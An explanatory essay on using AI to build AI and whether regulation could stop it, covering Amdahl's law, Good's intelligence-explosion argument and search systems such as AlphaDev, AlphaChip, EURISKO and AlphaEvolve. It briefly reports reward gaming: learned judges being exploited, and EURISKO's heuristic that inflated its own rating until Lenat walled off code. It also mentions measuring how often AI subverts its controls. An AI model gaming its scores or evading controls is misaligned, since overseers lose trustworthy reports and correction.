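# Using AI to design better AI, and whether regulation could stop it

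## How AI can help to build AI, and the argument that rules cannot stop it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Examples include a programmer asking a language model to write training code and a chip designer using an optimisation program to arrange the components of an AI processor. Some people want governments to limit the practice because AI that improves AI might advance faster than anyone can supervise it. Sceptics argue that no rule could limit it. They say the tools are ordinary software, the computers and knowledge exist all over the world, and no clear line separates a harmless narrow program from a dangerous general one.

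### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these through a training run, in which a program feeds the function large amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training requires compute, which means both processing power and the amount of calculation in a job. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication.

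Much of the work happens before and after the big training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI could take over at each stage. First, a researcher has an idea, for example that a change to the model's structure will let it learn more from the same data. AI systems can propose and rank such ideas. In one early experiment, they predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases they beat human experts. Next, someone has to turn the idea into code and collect data for a trial. Coding agents have improved greatly, and developers increasingly train models on data that other models generated.

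Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program. A large training run is harder, because staff must spread it over many machines, watch for signs of failure and use rules of thumb to intervene. AI could do some of this monitoring, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well it can. After training, researchers test the model and study the results for ideas about what to try next. AI systems already graph the results and find patterns across runs.

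Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts the same work into engineering and research in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Claude still had large gaps in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

### From optimisation tools to a closed loop

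Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small family of tasks. Many of the narrow systems that can help build AI are search programs, which generate many candidate designs, score them and keep the best, usually as the starting point for another round. A search program for chip layout needs no information about other subjects. It might propose thousands of layouts, estimate the length of wire in each and continue from those with the least wire.

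The evaluator does the scoring, and can be a test, a simulator, a proof checker or a judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for an evaluator with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker. It uses "judge" for a model trained or prompted to give scores, which has no such guarantee. The survey found that self-improvement works best where a formal check exists and worst where a model assesses its own output unaided. A system trained with a learned judge can end up exploiting the judge's errors.

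An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It reads files, runs code and uses the results to choose its next action. An agent with a good evaluator can do what a search program does, but on a much wider range of problems.

How automated the process is depends on who checks the changes. In the least automated case, a person reviews each one, like a programmer who reads every line a chatbot suggests. In the middle case, software scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, AI proposes, tests and adopts changes to its successor without human review. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed falls in the middle. Their evidence covers only what companies publish, however, and they warn that this leaves out the most advanced work.

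Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Under the looser definition, the practice is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, observes in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

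An AI that helps with one part of building AI does not meet the stricter definition, because the resulting gain may not improve the AI that helped. For example, a layout program might design a better chip, which is then used to train a better language model, but the layout program is no better at finding layouts than before.

There is also an arithmetical limit. Let AI take over a share *a* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at the old pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

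1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

a relation that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI the factor would be 2, because the human half still takes as long as it did.

The same formula allows much larger speed-ups when humans do very little of the work. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out that modest early gains can give a false impression of safety. Their paper, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. If the human share of the work falls from 50% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 times to 100 times. Real projects would gain less, since experiments occupy machines for hours or weeks however quickly the ideas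 arrive.

The work still left to humans may also be the hard part. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check automatically. A program cannot check the choice of a research question in this way, and he argues that gains on checkable tasks do not imply gains there. He is right about the evidence, but his argument is a weak basis for predicting that models will not learn to choose research questions well. Anthropic considers it possible that research judgement is another skill that models will lack for a time and then acquire.

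### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that such a process could run away is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a few sentences, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and fills out. The steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
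2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first such machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers spells out the fourth step, which Good left implicit. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation omits this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good still did not advocate restraint, and his abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

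Chalmers makes two conditions explicit. Intelligence must be comparable across systems, and each machine must do what it is capable of doing. He uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might be disinclined to design its own replacement.

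Good starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so his reasoning does not apply to a chip-layout program. In Chalmers's version, the explosion follows only if nobody prevents it. Whether governments could prevent it is a separate question, which the sceptics try to answer.

### The sceptical argument and its history

In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

1. Narrow optimisation tools already help to design algorithms, the procedures that all software follows.
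2. The compute and the knowledge this takes are widely available.
3. The boundary between narrow and general AI is vague.

The conclusion is that regulation cannot stop people from using AI to build AI.

The argument assumes that a regulator must define general AI and then regulate the tools themselves, wherever anyone runs them. A law could instead cover only the companies with the largest training runs, or require them to report what they automate. The three premises do not show that such a law would fail, though it might.

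Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made much the same case before today's language models existed. They were hardly neutral, since both were building an open-source AGI system and one of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They considered a ban at two moments, the first of which is before any breakthrough has persuaded the public that AGI is near. They argued that a ban at that point would restrict useful narrow AI, and that no American government would force search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997. They also argued that no inspector could stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better machine-learning program.

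They argued that after a breakthrough, which they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would press ahead while diplomats negotiated. Outsiders would also find a secret AI project much harder to spot than a nuclear test. They reported that a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts could not agree on a test to separate narrow systems from early general ones. The nearest precedent they could find for a slowdown was nuclear power, which affects one sector and has a clear definition.

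The hedge-fund example is a convincing argument against a ban on all machine learning. It is much weaker against a rule on very large training runs, because one programmer cannot start such a run unnoticed from an office computer.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss these arguments in their survey, along with proposals for review boards, treaties and relinquishment, which means abandoning research that could lead to AGI. They offer little support for the claim that narrow tools already design algorithms. Their remarks on AI in AI development concern a future in which AGIs do part of the work, and they say narrow AI often needs a complete redesign for each new task. Useful evidence for the claim would have to come from elsewhere, such as documented cases of real chips or training systems that use a narrow program's design, and controlled tests of whether AI makes researchers faster.

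The survey reports both sides of the argument about compute and knowledge. Several writers it cites hold that AGI needs far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is easier to develop in secret. The survey adds that cutting-edge research tends to require large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. It also cites Gwern Branwen's observation that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which are easy targets for regulation. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors but later decided that this could not work. Judging the premise requires knowing how much compute each kind of work takes, who owns the chips, and how soon others can copy a leading company's methods. A search program that runs on a rented server and a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may need very different amounts of compute.

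They come closest to agreeing with the sceptics on how vague the boundary is. They relay Goertzel and Pitt's point without disputing it, and note that their own division of AI into narrow and general is a simplification. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, also expects small improvements to blur the line, but says this will happen "in the absence of effective regulation". On his account, the blurring results from a lack of rules, so it doesn't prove that rules are impossible. Testing the premise would require checking whether the definitions in existing laws sort real systems correctly, and whether a workable rule needs this particular line at all.

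Sotala and Yampolskiy do not accept the sceptics' conclusion. They write that many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally, and although they are unsure which approach would work best, they list regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term. They do reject relinquishment, because they know of no general, multi-use technology that humanity has given up for good, but that claim is too narrow to support the sceptics' conclusion.

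### Three meanings of "stop"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stop", which can stand for quite different aims.

The sceptical premises are most convincing as objections to a ban on all use of AI in AI design. Officials would have to find and forbid ordinary optimisation software in universities, chip firms and private homes, and one country's cooperation would achieve little. Few people propose such a ban. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that most writers reject broad relinquishment, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured a "fine-grained" version that bans dangerous parts of a technology and lets general work continue.

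A second possible aim is to prevent a closed loop at the companies that build frontier models. A student running a search program on a laptop matters little to this aim, unless the student could also reach the frontier that way. Keep The Future Human, an online proposal, takes a related approach. It would close off AGI and superintelligence while developers went on building narrow systems and combining them under human oversight. The relevant evidence is how concentrated frontier compute is, how fast others catch up, and whether an inspector could tell real human review from a signature on work that nobody read.

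The most modest aim is to slow the process or make it visible. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for making it visible, including how researchers divide their time, how much of a company's research budget goes to capital such as computers rather than to staff, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. They suggest that governments set up confidential channels for the figures companies will not publish. Each metric is ambiguous alone, so they recommend reading several together. For example, it would be a warning sign if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Such reporting would not halt the process, but a government that wanted to prevent a closed loop would need these figures to know that one was forming.

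## Narrow search programs that have designed algorithms and chips

Narrow programs have designed sorting routines, chip layouts and parts of the training process for neural networks. The earliest case in this section dates from 1981. Few people would call any of these programs general, though a law might class them differently. They are a good test of the sceptics' claim that narrow tools already help to design algorithms.

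### How design by search works

A search program has four parts:

1. a space of designs, meaning every candidate the program can express;
2. a way to propose a candidate from that space;
3. an evaluator, which scores the candidate;
4. a rule for updating the search, so that the scores influence later proposals.

AlphaDev, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, has all four. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes using AlphaDev to look for fast routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. Its space of designs consists of sequences of assembly instructions, a processor's basic commands, such as copying a value or comparing two. AlphaDev proposes a routine by adding one instruction at a time. The evaluator runs the routine on test sequences and rewards speed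 and correctly sorted output.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. The network predicts which instruction to add next and how well the finished routine will do. A tree search uses these predictions to explore several continuations before choosing one, and the completed attempts become training data for the network.

Other search programs differ mainly in the updating rule. An evolutionary search makes random changes to copies of its best candidates. Random search has no updating rule; it draws candidates at random and keeps the best. Researchers use it as a baseline, because a complicated method that cannot beat it is not worth using.

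The best human routines took 18 instructions to sort three numbers, 28 for four and 46 for five. AlphaDev needed 17, 28 and 42. One of its savings came from removing a redundant comparison. The standard routine computed the smallest of three values, A, B and C, even though an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B would do. The researchers also proved that no routine for three numbers can have fewer than 17 instructions, by working through a space of about 10³² programs.

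Training AlphaDev took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's AI processors, with up to 512 further workers generating attempts. The team gave at least as much computing time to another search method, which made random changes to programs. This method failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing. When it started from a good human-written routine, it matched AlphaDev on all three tasks and used less compute. AlphaDev still did better on routines that handle inputs of varying length, where the number of instructions is a poor guide to speed.

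Programmers now use the routines. The researchers translated them into C++ and submitted them for review, and the open-source project LLVM added them to its standard C++ library. The routines sort five numbers up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 only about 1.7% faster. Nearly all software sorts data, so the benefit to AI development in particular is probably small.

### Faster matrix multiplication

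Matrix multiplication matters more to AI, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the standard method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying his method at both levels multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

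AlphaTensor, another DeepMind program, reduced the 49 to 47 for one kind of arithmetic. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe the problem with a three-dimensional grid of numbers, or tensor, *T*. An algorithm that uses *R* multiplications corresponds to a way of writing *T* as a sum of *R* simple pieces:

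*T* = *u*₁ ⊗ *v*₁ ⊗ *w*₁ + … + *u*ᵣ ⊗ *v*ᵣ ⊗ *w*ᵣ, with *r* = *R*

In each piece, *u* specifies which entries of the first matrix to add together, and *v* does the same for the second. The algorithm multiplies the two sums, and *w* specifies where the product goes in the answer.

AlphaTensor treats this as a single-player game. It starts from *T*, subtracts one piece per move and loses a point for each move. The goal is to reach a grid of zeros. Any game that reaches zero yields a correct algorithm, so the evaluator cannot accept a wrong answer. The search is difficult because most of the interesting cases allow more than 10¹² moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. Training took a week, with 64 processor cores for the network and 1,600 workers playing games.

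The saving of two multiplications in 49 compounds for large matrices, because a program can divide a matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block again, and save at every level. The number of multiplications for an *N* × *N* matrix grows roughly as *N* to the power 2.807 with the old method and 2.778 with the new one. For *N* = 4,096, which allows six levels, the new method needs about 22% fewer multiplications.

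Neural networks cannot use this improvement because it holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also found improvements in ordinary arithmetic for other matrix sizes, such as reducing the multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues then added measured running time to the score, and AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and on Google's own AI chip, the TPU. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other. These were benchmark results, and the paper reports no use of them in training a model. DeepMind has since worked on the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write programs.

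### Parts of the learning system itself

Other searches have looked for components of AI, such as a network's architecture (which layers it has and how they connect). Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to write descriptions of others. Their program built and trained each described network, measured its accuracy on examples held back from training, and used that accuracy as the first network's reward. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the best network misclassified 3.65% of test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the previous best network of a similar type. A second search produced a word-prediction component that also beat the standard human design.

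The image result took a lot of computation for such a small gain. *Neural Architecture Search*, a 2018 survey, reports that the search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, equivalent to at least 46 years on a single GPU. Researchers quickly found methods that needed less computation, but they disagreed about whether the learning in the search helped much. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared reinforcement learning with random search using equal compute. The best network from reinforcement learning was over 1% more accurate than the best from random search, and its top 25 networks were also better on average.

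Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more fairly and found that it rivalled the leading methods. Their version let candidate networks share trained parameters, so they didn't have to train each one from scratch. They also examined recent papers from the top conferences and found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the searches. All but two of the papers reported only their best architecture, apparently from a single run.

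If random search does nearly as well as a learned search, most candidates in the search space must already be good. Much of the credit then belongs to the people who defined the space. This helps those who doubt regulation could work in one way, since random search takes a few lines of code and no government could ban it. It also means architecture search automated less of the design work than the early results suggested.

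*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried to reduce the human contribution by building as little as possible into its search space. Its evolutionary search started from empty programs, changed them at random, and arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error. When the researchers started it from an existing algorithm, it added known refinements, such as gradually reducing the step size when the task required faster learning. The demonstration was striking, but developers already had these methods.

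A search with a smaller target produced something new. An optimiser is the rule that decides how far to move each parameter during training, and most developers use one called Adam or a relative of it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched a space of short programs and found an optimiser they named Lion. Let *g* be the gradient, which gives the direction in which a parameter should move, and *m* a running average of earlier gradients. Apart from a standard term that shrinks the parameters, Lion changes each parameter *θ* by the rule

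*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · sign(*β m* + (1 − *β*) *g*)

where *η* is the step size and *β* sets the weight of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every parameter moves by the same amount. As the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains, Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter, where Adam stores two.

The paper reports that Lion cut the compute for pre-training one image model by a factor of up to five, and for image-generating models by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models, which matter most to the present debate, Lion did about as well as Adam or better, though the researchers found no significant gain in some settings. Google adopted Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

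The search tested its candidates on small proxy tasks because a full training run for each would have cost too much. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for large language models, warns that a rule found this way may not carry over to full-scale training, and recommends careful checks across model sizes. Finding out whether the winning rule works at full scale therefore still requires expensive large runs.

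The most recent of these cases replaced the learning rule in reinforcement learning. People normally devise this rule, which determines how an agent changes its behaviour and predictions after each experience. In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it was still an open question whether a program could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. In 2025, a DeepMind team that included several of the same people published a stronger result in Nature, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues). They had a population of agents learn in many environments under a shared rule, and adjusted the rule according to how well the agents did.

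The rule outperformed every existing one on Atari video games, the field's best-known benchmark. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that it also worked on games not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack, and that a version discovered on a wider range of environments performed even better. The agents' predictions captured features of upcoming events, such as large rewards, that nobody had designed them to track.

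Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so a better rule could matter a great deal. But these tests were on games and do not establish that the rule would help with language models. It is also unclear whether this is the best way to search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between the available approaches.

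### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google has used a narrow program to help lay out the chips on which it trains AI, but outside researchers dispute how good the program is. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and far more small components called standard cells. The positions of the macros affect how far signals travel, and so the chip's speed and power use. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) presented the program, which Google later named AlphaChip. It lays a grid over the chip and places one macro at a time. Other software then positions the standard cells, and an evaluator estimates the layout's quality from wire length, density and congestion. Training the program on earlier designs is meant to make it faster and better on new ones.

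A version of the work published in Nature in 2021 claimed that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek says it has extended the technique for its own products.

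Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, led the public criticism. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he drew on two other evaluations to argue that the program did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps improvements but also accepts some bad changes, fewer as the run goes on, to avoid getting stuck early. Markov published a later version of the paper, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in the magazine Communications of the ACM. According to a news report in the same magazine, he put the running times at about 32 hours for Google's method, 12.5 for annealing and three minutes for a commercial tool.

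Google's researchers replied that the main evaluation had not tested their method properly because the evaluators had skipped the practice on earlier designs, used 26 workers to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon and chosen older chip technologies. The researchers argued that the practice matters because it cut the time to reach a given quality on one public design from 48 hours to six. They also objected that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored the other evaluation and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Nature investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum, not a correction. The publisher of Communications of the ACM has attached a notice to Markov's article saying that it is investigating his disclosures.

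The original evaluators then repeated their tests to meet the technical objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised in late 2025, used the pre-trained version that Google had released. They raised the number of workers to 256, doubled the recommended training and added designs in modern 7-nanometre technology. On nine test cases:

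- Annealing got the best score on Google's own quality estimate in six, and versions of AlphaChip in the other three.
- The commercial tool produced the shortest wiring in all but one.
- AlphaChip beat annealing on the total delay of late signals in six.
- On the six cases with larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five.

On one large design, the pre-trained AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 hours of computing time on a single processor, while annealing used 896 hours and the commercial tool used fewer than three.

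These tests are the best public evidence, and they make it hard to argue that AlphaChip is generally superior. They do not show how well it works inside Google, where it can be trained on the company's private designs. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with conventional placement software, because they wanted to test the claims in the Nature paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean cite a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which their program beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms forbid them to publish the details, so outsiders cannot check the result.

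*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn and recommends learning from human experts' layouts.

The sceptics' claim about narrow tools holds whichever side is right. If the critics are right, Google could have got similar or better layouts from simulated annealing or a commercial tool, which are even more ordinary programs and need far less compute. A ban on software that helps design AI chips would have to cover those programs too, and chip designers have relied on such tools for decades.

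### EURISKO and the revision of its own rules

Unlike the programs described so far, EURISKO could redesign its own method of search to a limited extent. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try, in the same form as the designs it worked on, so it could apply one heuristic to another (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). In one run, it followed a rule to generalise whatever had often succeeded, and loosened the conditions of a successful heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules against that kind of change, one of which it kept permanently.

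EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet under a trillion-credit budget. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. EURISKO evaluated its designs in simulated battles, which each took between two and 30 minutes. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own* puts the number of battles at about 10,000, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

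Lenat reported that every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. His impression was that he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and he wrote that neither could have won alone. He also conceded that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit.

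The program had a more practical success in chip design. Lenat and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, used it to look for components of three-dimensional circuits. It found a compact device that performed two logical operations at once, and the team made this the building block of their designs.

EURISKO is the closest of these cases to recursive self-improvement. In 1981 it learned that a good fleet is nearly, but not quite, extreme, and this rule helped it quickly design a key ship for 1982. But these gains did not compound for long. In set theory and number theory it found no powerful new heuristics, and its changes to its own control code always introduced bugs. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule discovered something valuable. Lenat had to put part of the code beyond the program's reach to stop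 this. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, notes that he never released the source code and that his later work based on EURISKO seems to have had no other practical benefit.

### The human share of the work

In all these cases people decided what the program could propose and how its proposals were scored, and both choices limit what a search can find. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of a program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics. It might rediscover Newton's laws, but it could never discover relativity, because the simulator has no relativistic effects. AlphaTensor's developers similarly restricted the numbers it could use in an algorithm, typically to the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss efficient algorithms that need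 other numbers.

Good designs must also be common enough to find. EURISKO's chip search found an interesting device about once in every 500 plausible candidates, and Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. Computers can now search far more candidates. The random-change search that DeepMind compared with AlphaDev went through as many as 31 trillion programs on its hardest task. Searches with more compute still need an evaluator, and they can exploit its errors more easily.

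It is hard to tell from the published cases how often such searches succeed, because researchers rarely write up a search that found nothing, and no one has counted the attempts that companies abandoned. The cases show that narrow programs can design useful parts of AI systems, but not how much of AI's progress is due to these programs.

People also controlled what happened to the designs. Reviewers checked AlphaDev's routines before they entered the C++ library. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean recall that the engineers who build Google's TPUs took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after the program was beating human experts on the team's measures. Only EURISKO routinely changed its own rules without human approval, and Lenat looked over the results every morning.

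## Search programs that use language models to write algorithms

Since 2023, researchers have built search programs in which a language model proposes candidate algorithms. Older evolutionary searches changed programs at random or by hand-written rules, and most of the results were useless. A language model trained on large amounts of code can suggest changes that a competent programmer might try. It works on ordinary program text, so researchers don't have to define a special set of moves for each problem, as AlphaTensor's developers did, but they still have to supply the evaluator.

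### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made the approach credible, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. Its best-known result was on the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote versions of a short function that builds such a set, and an evaluator checked each set and counted its points. Some of the sets were larger than any mathematicians knew of.

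Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve as the step from single functions to entire codebases. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with FunSearch, which changed 10 to 20 lines of Python, needed an evaluator that could finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and it can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and spend hours testing a candidate on AI chips.

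The user gives AlphaEvolve a program that already works, however badly, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from an archive, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and an instruction to suggest an improvement.
3. A language model writes a change, in the form of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
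4. The system applies the change and runs the scoring function. Easy tests come first, and only promising candidates go on to the harder ones.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the archive, for use in later rounds.

In one illustration, a language model is given a program to improve, which trains a network to classify images. The model suggests adding layers and replacing the Adam optimiser with a close variant, and gives its reasons. A random edit would almost never make several sensible changes at once.

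The archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a search that builds only on its current best program can get stuck. Most proposals came from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a few better ones came from the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro. When the researchers removed the archive or used only a small model, results on matrix multiplication got clearly worse. AlphaEvolve therefore improves when its language model does, which the earlier search programs did not.

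The model makes each proposal in one go and cannot test its edit first. The University of Virginia's *Module: Coding Agents* describes a system Nvidia built in March 2026 to remove this restriction. The proposal step uses a full coding agent, which can run code, find out why it is slow and try again.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Unlike AlphaTensor's method for this size, it works for ordinary and complex numbers. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

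### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A poor assignment wastes capacity, for example when a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

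−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the highest score. The last two terms penalise imbalance. A machine on which the job would take half of both resources scores −3. One on which it would take 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, so Borg prefers the first.

The team tested the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent data that the search had not used, and then installed it across all of Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The team preferred it to a rule from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

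AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. One of the kernels used in training multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These gains did not come from the 48-multiplication method.

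These two figures imply that the kernel originally took up about 5% of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, which saves 19%. For that to equal 1% of the whole, the kernel's share must have been

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

Amdahl's law limited the gain, since even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. The search also saved labour. It took days, while engineers usually need months to tune such a kernel.

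AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, although software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. It made one version of attention, a core operation in language models, run 32% faster.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design TPUs, and that in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, a task that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview for Google's cloud customers and note in an update that AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

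All these figures come from Google, which has not published a count of failed attempts. The scheduling and Gemini results are fairly convincing even so, because Google measured them on systems in daily use. Klarna's result is harder to interpret, since a model that nobody had carefully optimised would be much easier to speed up than Gemini. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. A 1% saving in training time is a case of AI improving AI, but it does little to make the next improvement easier to find.

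### Expertise and open copies

The language model writes the code, but people may have to work hard to define the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. However, Hiverge, a company that set a speed record for training a small image classifier, announced that expertise was no longer a prerequisite for breakthroughs. The evaluation group METR quotes this claim in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

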